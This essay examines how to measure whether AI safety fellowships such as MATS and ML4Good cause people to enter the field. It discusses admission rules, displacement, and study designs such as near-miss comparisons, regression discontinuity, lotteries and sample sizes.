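Holton and Yagudin counted conversions for AI Safety Camp because they thought of a field's output as the number of researchers multiplied by their effort, their productivity and how well the field assigns them to projects. Only the number of researchers can grow without limit. That is a good reason to care about conversion over decades, but productivity and assignment could still improve a lot within a few years. Holton agreed with Kidd that the camp and MATS work at different stages, with MATS as the next step for many camp participants. A funder may therefore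 need both, since acceleration programs depend on someone else to interest people in the field first.

### Do a few exceptional fellows produce most of the value?

Several people replied to Thomas-Walters that averages are the wrong measure because a few participants matter far more than the rest. One suggested that a single person in a cohort of 60 might account for half of its impact. Someone who rates applicants for ML4Good wrote that its bootcamps of about 15 people are run mostly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. According to this rater, ML4Good admits the others partly because it can't be sure who the best three will be.

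Thomas-Walters said that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to find a job in the field without help. A program might therefore make the most difference to people near the admission cutoff, even if each of them achieves less.

Suppose a program admits 60 people. If they worked in the field, 59 of them would each contribute one unit of impact, and the other, a star, would contribute 59. The program raises the ordinary fellows' chance of entering the field from 60% to 80%, and the star's from 95% to 98%. It therefore adds an expected 11.8 units through the ordinary fellows and 1.8 through the star. The star would produce half of the cohort's impact if everyone entered the field, but accounts for only 13% of what the program adds.

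The case for admitting the star is stronger if the program also speeds up entry into the field. If six months is a tenth of a career in the field, bringing everyone in six months sooner adds about 5.6 units for the star and 3.5 for the others, and the star's share of the program's effect rises to about a third. If the program led the star to found an organization that doubled their impact, it would add roughly another 56 units, far more than everything else combined.

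Thomas-Walters is therefore probably right that exceptional people would enter the field anyway, but the long-tail argument can still succeed if a program changes what they do there. Apollo Research may be an example, since its founder was already doing safety research before joining MATS. A program that makes this argument should have evidence that it improved its best fellows' work, not just a list of their achievements.

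It would also help if programs could identify these people in advance. The ML4Good reviewer couldn't remember anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted turning out to be in the top tenth. But the informal exercise that LawrenceC described suggests that first impressions are a poor guide to who will stand out. If so, the long-tail argument is a reason to admit more people rather than choose more carefully, at least where mentors have time.

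### A rule for admissions

A program that wanted to maximize conversion would rank applicants by this product:

value of a place = value of the person if in the field × rise in their chance of entry

Suppose an insider has a 90% chance of entering the field without the program and a 95% chance with it. For an undecided applicant, the chance rises from 40% to 70%, and for a long shot, from 5% to 10%. The gains are 5, 30 and 5 percentage points. If we count only the program's effect on entry, the insider and the long shot must each be six times as productive as the undecided applicant to deserve the place, so the rule doesn't favor inexperience for its own sake.

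Including acceleration makes the comparison fairer to the insider:

expected years gained = rise in chance of entry × years a convert stays + chance of entering anyway × years saved

Suppose converts stay for five years and the program saves six months for anyone who would have entered anyway.

| Applicant | Chance of entry | Years from conversion | Years from acceleration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
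| Insider | 90% → 95% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Undecided | 40% → 70% | 1.50 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| Long shot | 5% → 10% | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

The insider now needs to be only about 2.4 times as productive as the undecided applicant, or 1.5 times if converts stay for two years. But if both are equally productive, the insider deserves the place only when the program saves more than half the time a convert would stay, or two and a half years in this example, and few fellowships could plausibly save anyone that much.

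A 2.4-fold difference in productivity is easy to believe. If the ML4Good reviewer is right that the best three participants often achieve more than the other 12 combined, those three achieve, on average, over four times as much as the others. That would justify admitting an insider if the program counts acceleration, but not if it counts only conversion. However, the reviewer's comparison is a rough impression, and programs can't reliably predict such differences from an application.

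As the job training research suggests, it is even harder to judge how much admission would raise someone's chance of entering the field. Programs could at least ask applicants what they will do if rejected and what other offers they have. But if applicants knew that a program preferred people who needed it, some would hide their other offers, just as they now have reason to exaggerate their commitment. The rule is probably better for comparing broad groups, such as people who already have a safety grant and software engineers who have never worked on safety, than for ranking individuals.

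Mentors' preferences can also change the answer. If a mentor would willingly take the undecided applicant, the rule applies unchanged. If the mentor would be likely to leave when asked to do so, the program has to multiply the undecided applicant's gain by the chance that the mentor stays. When the two applicants are equally productive, the insider is the better choice if that chance is below about 41% (0.70 ÷ 1.70). When the insider is twice as productive, the threshold rises to 82%.

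### Should programs screen for commitment?

The main argument for screening is that training people who then leave uses up places and mentors' time that could have gone to others. Some advocates therefore want programs to interview applicants about their motives, require an introductory course first, or pay about 30% less than technology internships. They made these suggestions after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to the field. Money is now less scarce, as Kairos's $50 million grant shows, but mentors' time is still scarce.

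In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek agrees that fellows who care less about the field's mission may be less likely to stay, but points out that a program can make more difference to the ones who stay. The admission rule already accounts for both effects. Admission makes little difference to an applicant who will probably leave either way, but a lot to one who will probably stay only if admitted. Screening out everyone without a long-standing commitment would exclude both applicants.

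The more serious worry is that people will use their training to make AI more powerful. Someone who helped recruit at AI safety workshops between 2018 and 2020 described the participant whose plans had changed most obviously. This person seemed uninterested at first, then decided to work on AI safety, and a few months later left a job outside machine learning to work on AI capabilities at OpenAI. The recruiter still thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm.

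MATS's evidence on how often its alumni go on to work on capabilities is mixed. Of the three early alumni who told MATS that they worked on capabilities, one was on the pretraining team at Anthropic. Another described their work as "AI safety-boosting startups", so work labeled as capabilities isn't always work that safety researchers would regret. Someone at MATS later wrote in a forum comment that eight alumni work in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. At that ratio, if 75% of alumni work in safety, about 9% work on capabilities, several times the share in the 2024 survey.

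How much this matters depends on the harm one extra capabilities researcher does. For example, the program might raise an uncommitted engineer's chance of safety work from 10% to 40%, and of capabilities work from 20% to 25%, while the insider has no chance of working on capabilities. If one capabilities researcher cancels out the work of h safety researchers, the engineer's place is worth 0.30 − 0.05h and the insider's is worth 0.05, counting only conversion. The engineer should get the place unless h is greater than 5.

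The same person at MATS thought one typical new safety researcher outweighs about 100 new capabilities researchers, or perhaps 10, which would make h between 0.01 and 0.1. The usual reason is that far more people already work on capabilities, so one more makes less difference there. If this is even roughly right, fear of helping capabilities research is a poor reason to reject uncommitted applicants.

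But these numbers describe typical researchers. Some critics believe that early efforts to interest people in AI risk helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this outweighed all the good those efforts did. Others reply that anyone who blames the efforts for the companies should also credit them with much of the movement concerned about catastrophic risks. If a program attracts a few people who could start or lead a major AI company, it seems worth finding out why they want to join. For a typical engineer applying to a bootcamp, what they would probably do otherwise matters more than why they applied.

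### Who would have filled the job?

Displacement can cancel out the gains from both conversion and acceleration. If a fellow takes a job that an equally good candidate would have filled, the field gains nothing, whether the fellow is a convert or just arrived early. Suppose a program converts ten people and seven of them take such jobs. The field gains three people, or slightly more if some of the displaced candidates find other work in it.

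A strong new researcher may take a job from the runner-up, who then takes one from somebody weaker, and so on until someone near the hiring bar is left without a job. A reader of Arb Research's assessment made the same point about grants, and Holton agreed. When someone proposes an excellent project, the second-best project still gets funded, and the weakest project that would otherwise have received money gets none.

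If the number of jobs is fixed, someone a program brings into the field displaces the weakest candidate who would otherwise have been hired, and adds only the difference in value between them. That difference is large for an exceptional recruit and almost zero for one barely good enough to be hired. This is a better reason to select strong applicants than their placement rate, but it doesn't justify choosing people who would have entered the field anyway. Displacement matters less where employers create posts for good candidates, or where researchers bring in money from outside the field, such as government research grants.

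Evidence from 2026 suggests that displacement is a serious problem in junior research. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows to graduate during the year, while Kidd estimates that the whole field has only 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. In interviews for MATS, Teichman found many talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Employers also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. Teichman describes the findings as a synthesis of impressions, and few of the interviews concerned governance. Still, MATS mostly trains early-career researchers, so it had little to gain from reporting that they were plentiful.

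Other roles seem much harder to fill. Żurek reports shortages of research managers, senior operations staff and grantmakers, with only 30 to 60 grantmakers working on AI safety worldwide. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Hiring one fewer usually means the money goes unspent for longer. A recruiter has reason to make the job sound important, but if the post is even partly right, very little of a good new grantmaker's work would have been done without them.

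The evidence on founders is less clear. lukeprog (2025) wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that Coefficient Giving received no promising applications for most of the activities it would like to fund. Żurek found no solid data showing that the field has too few founders, and thought it might instead lack the means to support them. Kidd thinks a shortage of founders and field-builders is among the main limits on the field's growth. Kidd's essay *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that growth would be worthwhile even if it lowered the average quality of researchers. This argument is easier to accept if founders create jobs for those researchers than if more people compete for the same jobs.

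Thomas-Walters found no program that had published anything on displacement. The nearest evidence came from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. This would take a manager a few minutes. Records of how long vacancies stay open and how often employers readvertise them would show which roles are hard to fill.

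Until someone collects that information, the admission rule and the reported shortages are both reasons to favor experienced people from outside the field. A senior engineering manager or government official who has never worked on AI risk may be unlikely to enter without help, and may have skills that employers can't easily find. MATS's scoring for experimental research puts such people at a disadvantage because it marks down research experience from distant fields. The Founding & Field-Building track that MATS opened in autumn 2026 could suit them better, if its mentors choose people who weren't already on their way into the field.

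## What comparison would separate selection from effect?

A lottery among qualified applicants would best separate selection from effect, because chance alone would decide who got a place. The most practical option is to compare people whom a program narrowly admitted with people it narrowly rejected, using application scores it already holds. Most programs are too small to learn much from this on their own, so several would have to pool their data.

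### Five comparisons, from weakest to strongest

| Comparison group | Selection it removes | Selection that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| All rejected applicants | Hearing of the program and applying | Everything staff and mentors used to choose |
| Rejected applicants with similar commitment and credentials | Also, differences that the application form recorded | Differences that nobody recorded |
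| Near-miss applicants | Also, most differences in the admission score | A small gap in scores, and judgments made outside the score |
| Applicants on either side of the cutoff, adjusted for score (regression discontinuity) | Also, the remaining gap in scores | Judgments made outside the score |
| Losers of a lottery among qualified applicants | All selection by staff and mentors among those in the draw | None at admission, though refusals and lost contact can still bias the result |

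The simplest design compares participants with everyone the program rejected. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit suggested paying each rejected applicant $50 to say what they were doing now. But much of the gap between the two groups can be selection bias. In the earlier hypothetical, Program A placed 80% of its participants, while 40% of its rejected applicants entered the field, and only 10 points of that 40-point gap were the program's effect. The comparison is most informative when the gap is small. Since the bias usually favors participants, a fellowship whose fellows did barely better than everyone it rejected would probably have a small effect.

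Matching removes more of the bias. Suppose 80% of Program A's participants had a record of commitment to AI safety when they applied, compared with 40% of its rejected applicants. Among the rejected, 70% of the committed people and 20% of the others entered the field. If the evaluator reweights the rejected group so that 80% of it is committed, its entry rate rises from 40% to 60% (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20), and the gap with participants falls from 40 points to 20. Ten points of bias remain because the committed people the program admitted had better prospects than those it rejected. A mentor might have noticed this difference in an interview without recording it.

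An evaluator can also compare how much each group changed, which removes any fixed difference between them. The nearest example Thomas-Walters could find in effective altruism was a 2024 study by Fodor and Tidmarsh, who surveyed attendees of EAGx conferences in this way. But people who apply to a fellowship may already be getting more involved in AI safety, and those whose interest is growing fastest may be more likely to get in. Fellows would then change more than the comparison group even if the fellowship had no effect.

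Near-miss applicants are rejected applicants who scored just below the admission line. Suppose a program scores people out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. Without the program, people at the line would have a 60% chance of entering the field, and that chance rises by one percentage point with each extra point of score. Attending the program raises anyone's chance by 12 percentage points. Comparing people up to 5 points above the line with people up to 5 points below it gives entry rates of about 74.5% and 57.5%. This gap of 17 percentage points includes 5 from selection bias, because the admitted group scored 5 points higher on average.

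A regression discontinuity design removes those 5 points too. The evaluator estimates how entry rises with the score, then measures the jump at the cutoff:

chance of entry = a + b × (score − cutoff) + effect × admitted

Here "admitted" is 1 for people above the line and 0 for people below it. In the example, the chance of entry is 72% just above the line and 60% just below it, which gives the correct effect of 12 points. The slope b can differ on the two sides. The method assumes that only admission changes abruptly at the cutoff, which would be false if staff raised a favorite applicant from 69 to 70.

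When the score only partly decides who gets in, which statisticians call a fuzzy design, the evaluator divides the jump in entry to the field at the cutoff by the jump in participation. If scoring above the cutoff raises participation from 10% to 80% and entry by 7 percentage points, the effect of participating is 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10 percentage points. This effect applies to people whose place depended on which side of the cutoff they scored.

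A lottery removes the need to adjust for differences between applicants. Staff decide who is good enough, draw names for the places, and later compare winners with losers. The two groups should be about equal even in traits nobody measured, such as commitment. The result also applies to everyone in the draw, including the strongest applicants. Winners who turn down their places must stay in the winners' group, because removing them would reintroduce selection effects.

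### The study that Thomas-Walters proposes

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters proposes using the scores programs gave past applicants to identify people near the cutoff, then looking up what they were doing 18 months after the decision. The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety, and the secondary outcome would be publications. Researchers would find both in public records, and several programs would pool their data. If the pooled data still included too few people near the cutoffs for a discontinuity design, Thomas-Walters would settle for comparing admitted and near-miss applicants directly.

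As with Program A, a single count can't distinguish conversion from acceleration. Thomas-Walters later suggested also comparing how long people took to get their first role. For older cohorts, researchers could check now whether a gap after one year had closed after three.

A comparison based on public records could overstate the program's effect if staff know where their fellows went but have lost touch with the people they rejected. Suppose half of each group works in the field, and staff can trace 90% of fellows but only 70% of near-miss applicants. Counting untraced people as outside the field gives rates of 45% and 35%, so a program with no effect appears to raise the rate by 10 percentage points. Researchers should therefore search equally hard for both groups and report how many people they failed to find in each.

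One commenter, who works in global health, distrusted retrospective studies because a program could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result was flattering. A good remedy from the discussion is to publish the outcome definitions and the planned analysis before anyone sees the data, and to have someone classify the applicants' careers without knowing who got in. That person would need copies of the profiles with the fellowship removed, since many fellows list it.

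### A model from research grants

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a competition much like a selective fellowship. A Dutch funder awards grants of €250,000 to researchers who recently finished a PhD, and every winner has a higher review score than every loser. The sociologists compared winners and losers ranked within two places of the funding cutoff.

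| Later outcome | Narrowly lost | Narrowly won |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the funder's mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won that grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in later funding. Away from the cutoff, applicants with neighboring ranks did not differ significantly in later grant success, which is good evidence that winning, not ability, caused the gap at the cutoff. Winning did not cause a jump in publications or citations, so the grant seems to have helped careers without measurably improving research output. A fellowship could do the same, so a study should not treat jobs as proof of better research.

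Part of the gap arose because narrow losers applied for the next grant less often. According to the percentages in the table, a quarter of the losers who applied won it, compared with 44% of the winners who applied. The difference in application rates explains roughly a third to a half of the gap in grants won, depending on the order of the calculation.

Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants can overstate a fellowship's effect, because it measures acceptance against rejection, and rejection can discourage people, as LawrenceC had seen happen. Suppose 50% of a group would enter AI safety if the fellowship did not exist, 45% after being rejected by it, and 60% after attending. The measured gap is 15 percentage points, but attending adds only 10. The other five come from discouraging rejected applicants.

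Later research by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how science works, supports the pattern of success leading to success. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* found this pattern across several funders and countries. The study covered more than 100,000 grant applications, according to *The Matthew Effect*, an article from VSE, a university in Prague. The study also shows that evaluators can pool admissions data from separate organizations, though funders handle far more applications than fellowships do.

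### A model from a start-up accelerator

*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) provides the closest model for studying a cohort program. It examines Start-Up Chile, a government program that gave new companies about $40,000 and shared office space for six months. Outside judges scored the applications, and 616 of 3,258 applicants took part over seven cohorts.

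Start-Up Chile also used a pitch competition to choose about a fifth of participants for extra schooling. These participants met monthly with staff, other founders and industry experts, and got more chances to meet useful people. Since each stage had its own cutoff, the economists could estimate the effect of money and space alone, and then the effect of adding schooling.

There was no evidence that money and office space alone improved fundraising, growth or survival. For companies near the pitch competition's cutoff, adding schooling had three effects within 4.75 years. It raised the chance of securing further finance by 21%, increased the average amount raised from about $37,000 to $112,000, and doubled the average number of employees from 0.9 to 1.8.

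The schooling result deserves some caution, because only 59 of the 276 companies in the pitch competitions received the schooling. Leatherbee was also on Start-Up Chile's advisory board during the research. But the economists collected outcomes for all applicants from the web, much as Thomas-Walters proposes, and two surveys supported the same conclusion. The economists also checked whether losing the pitch competition had discouraged people, and found some evidence that it hadn't, though they couldn't rule it out.

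A fellowship could use the same approach to learn which of its services matter. MATS, for example, offers some fellows an extension. Comparing fellows who narrowly got one with those who narrowly missed out would show what the extra months add, without involving anyone rejected from the main program.

### How many people would a study need?

Consider two groups of n people, with about half of them entering the field. The smallest difference that a study could reliably detect is

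2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the difference between the groups varies by chance. Multiplying it by 2.8 gives the size of a true effect that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting at the conventional 5% significance level.

| People in each group | Smallest reliably detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 60 | 26 points |
| 120 | 18 points |
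| 300 | 11 points |
| 600 | 8 points |
| 1,600 | 5 points |

A study with 60 people in each group would therefore detect a true effect as large as 10 points only about one time in five. The observed gap would have to be at least 18 points to be statistically significant, so any significant positive result would overstate the true effect by about 80% or more. Small programs that published only their significant results would, as a group, look far better than they are.

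A disappointing result would be equally hard to interpret. With 60 people in each group, an observed gap of 5 points would be compatible with anything from a 13-point loss to a 23-point gain. One commenter feared that readers would take such a result to mean the program didn't work. Another replied that this conclusion would need a different test, one that could rule out effects large enough to matter. Funders have to decide anyway, and even an imprecise estimate can improve their decision if they treat it as one piece of evidence among several.

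A comparison within MATS alone may be large enough to detect a big effect. For summer 2026, MATS made 126 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. Those 63 are a near-miss group, because mentors had ranked them as people they might take. Comparing all 126 with the 63 could reliably detect a difference of about 22 percentage points. Adding earlier cohorts would make smaller differences detectable, if MATS kept similar records for them.

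A discontinuity design needs many more people than a simple comparison between two groups. Only applicants near the cutoff are useful, and when the score alone decides admission, no admitted applicant has the same score as a rejected one. The evaluator therefore has to estimate how outcomes change with score as well as the jump at the cutoff. If scores are evenly spread on both sides, this doubles the standard error and quadruples the number of people needed, from 600 to 2,400 in each group to detect a difference of 8 percentage points. In a fuzzy design where crossing the cutoff raises participation by 70 percentage points, that number roughly doubles.

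Pooling programs could supply enough people for the simpler comparison. MATS has had 631 participants and ERA more than 200, while *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* puts Pivotal's alumni at 129. That makes about 960, including some people who attended more than one program. If a third of them were close enough to a cutoff, and each had a comparable near-miss applicant, the study would have about 320 people in each group. Comparing the groups directly could reliably detect a difference of 11 points, while with a discontinuity design the difference would have to be at least 22 points. For now, the direct comparison is the better choice, even though it leaves a little selection bias.

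Programs score applicants on different scales, but evaluators could pool their data by measuring each applicant's distance from the cutoff in ranks, as Bol and colleagues did. The result would still be an average across programs, and Thomas-Walters accepts that it would not show how well any single program works.

### Is there a cutoff to study?

In summer 2026, MATS used a numerical score to decide which applicants for experimental research reached the mentors, apart from a few special routes. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who passed in the ordinary way, and none of the 892 whom MATS had stopped at this stage. Applicants on either side of the cutoff therefore had almost no chance of a place, so comparing them would reveal nothing about the fellowship's effect.

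MATS also let some people through by special routes, so an analysis that assumed the score alone decided who advanced would be wrong about them. Fourteen got through for excellent coding test results, and mentors ranked five of them. Another 133 got through because a language model had recommended them for particular mentors, and mentors ranked 22 of them.

The relevant cutoffs are in each mentor's ranking of applicants. An evaluator could compare the last person who got an offer from each mentor with the first person on that mentor's waiting list, which would also keep differences between mentors from distorting the result. But with about 100 mentors and 126 offers, most lists are short. A mentor's first choice may also be more committed than the second, which would make rank less arbitrary than a difference of a few points on a score. The evaluator would need to check whether the two groups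 had similar application records.

Some programs use a fixed standard instead of a fixed number of places. A reviewer for ML4Good said that if 15 of 100 applicants pass, the program may run a bootcamp for 15, but would have taken 25 if 25 had passed. The near-miss comparison still works here, because some applicants fall just above or just below the standard, and the reviewer expected little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates. A lottery would be harder to justify, because the program would have to turn away qualified people it had room for.

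In other cases, organizers may pass over strong applicants because those applicants have less to gain. Jacob's *Lateral Workshop applications* describes a three-day program for experienced professionals that received more than 700 applications. The organizers expanded the program after seeing how good the applicants were, but still turned away some top candidates and gave priority to people they thought they could help more. If the rejected candidates were more likely to enter the field anyway, a near-miss comparison would make the workshop look less effective than it was.

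Noise in the scores mostly helps an evaluator, but it is a problem when reviewers mean different things by the same score. One commenter had run a technical hiring round that failed because panel members disagreed about what made a strong candidate, and the final score hid this disagreement. Programs could check for this by comparing different reviewers' scores for the same application.

### Whom would the result describe?

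A comparison at the cutoff measures the effect on marginal applicants. It can't show whether a few exceptional fellows justify a program, because the program rejected nobody like them. Thomas-Walters thinks the result would still help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but would be less useful for deciding whether the program should exist. Pooling programs with different standards would cover a wider range of people, as the study of exam schools did by using several cutoffs.

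Many near-miss applicants will also attend other programs. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* argues that every organization should direct the people it rejects toward better-suited fellowships and ways to improve their skills. Suppose a fellowship adds 20 percentage points to people's chance of entering the field, and 30% of its near-miss applicants get the same benefit elsewhere. The measured gap between fellows and near-miss applicants is then only 14 points. That is the right figure for a funder deciding whether to keep one fellowship while the others continue, but it understates the combined effect of all fellowships.

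Researchers should keep all applicants in the group to which the original decision assigned them, including near-miss applicants who later join another program or reapply and get in. They should also record which programs each person attended later. The near-miss applicants who kept trying are probably the most committed, so leaving them out would make the fellowship look more effective than it is.

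Comparing programs with each other would not separate selection from effect. A commenter on *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* suggested following participants of MATS, SPAR, PIBBSS, ERA and other programs over several years. Such a study could show whose alumni do best, but the commenter acknowledged that there might be many confounders (other differences that could explain the result). The study would also need to follow each program's rejected applicants.

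### Using past applicants' data

Fellowship applicants gave their information so that staff could decide whom to admit. Thomas-Walters therefore warns that programs shouldn't simply reuse it to study careers. They would need either new consent or a documented assessment of "legitimate interests". This is a legal basis under European data protection law for using personal data without consent when the purpose outweighs the effect on people's privacy. Researchers should replace names with codes and report nothing about individuals.

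Asking for consent could reintroduce nonresponse bias. If 80% of former fellows agreed but only 30% of rejected applicants did, and those who had stayed in the field were more likely to agree, the comparison group would look more successful than it was. If an assessment of legitimate interests showed that the research was justified, it would allow a more complete study. For future cohorts, Thomas-Walters recommends a checkbox on the application form. Programs should make clear that the answer won't affect anyone's chance of admission.

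### Should a program randomize a cohort?

The commenter from global health wanted MATS to randomize admission among its best applicants for one round. This would show whether the program helps and how. For example, it might get more people into jobs without getting them better ones. Measuring the program's effect on career progress could take three to five years.

Ryan Kidd of MATS doubted that this would be worthwhile. Kidd thought every cohort counts because so little time is left before powerful AI. MATS also can't make its volunteer mentors accept fellows they didn't choose. The program's most important results, such as new organizations and senior hires, tend to appear 6 to 18 months after it ends, which Kidd considered a long time to wait.

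Thomas-Walters replied that this urgency favors the retrospective study. It wouldn't randomize anyone, give a mentor an unwanted fellow or make any cohort worse. It would also avoid most of the wait, because earlier cohorts finished long ago. This answers Kidd's practical objections well, but the two designs still aren't equally reliable. If mentors notice commitment that isn't reflected in any score, the effect of that commitment could look like an effect of the program in a retrospective study.

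A smaller lottery could avoid most of the drawbacks. Each mentor would fill most places as usual, then name two people they would be equally happy to take for the last one, and MATS would pick one at random. No mentor would have to supervise anyone they had not chosen. If 63 pairs took part in one cohort, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 25 points. Detecting a 10-point difference would take roughly six such cohorts. Kidd is therefore right that MATS would probably learn little about its average effect from a single randomized round, but it could eventually learn a lot by running small lotteries routinely.

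Some people felt a lottery would be unfair to the best applicant if that person lost. Another commenter replied that rankings are already noisy, so a lottery would be fair if the program explained it in advance. The program could also give losers a certificate confirming that they had qualified. This would help them with employers, but it would reduce the fellowship's measured effect, since losers would get part of its value as a credential.

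Randomized trials are possible even when a place in a program can change someone's life. *Malengo Impact Model Update, Fall 2025* (2025) reports early results from a trial of a program that helps students from Uganda study abroad. Malengo differs from AI safety talent programs because it doesn't depend on volunteer mentors who insist on choosing each student.

### Have any studies begun?

ML4Good aims to include a comparison group for its next cohort, which seems to be the only public commitment so far. Thomas-Walters has offered to help design a study, and someone at the Centre for Effective Altruism suggested seeking money from its Infrastructure Fund.

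The main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also shown signs of interest. Its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (August 2026) announced about $13 million for 28 organizations that help people move into high-impact careers. Coefficient Giving noticed that applicants monitored their outcomes in very different ways, and was "considering an internal project to help set and share clearer standards". One grant pays for measuring the long-term effects of the ODI Fellowship, which places early-career economists in the governments of low- and middle-income countries.

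Shared standards would make pooling easier, but only if they covered rejected applicants. Coefficient Giving judged many of the career programs by how many high-impact career moves they could bring about for their budget. If every program defined such a move the same way but counted moves only among its participants, placement rates would be comparable, but the programs' effects would still be unknown. At a minimum, each program would also need to record every applicant's score, the admission decision and the reason for any exception, then look up the careers of admitted and rejected applicants on the same date.
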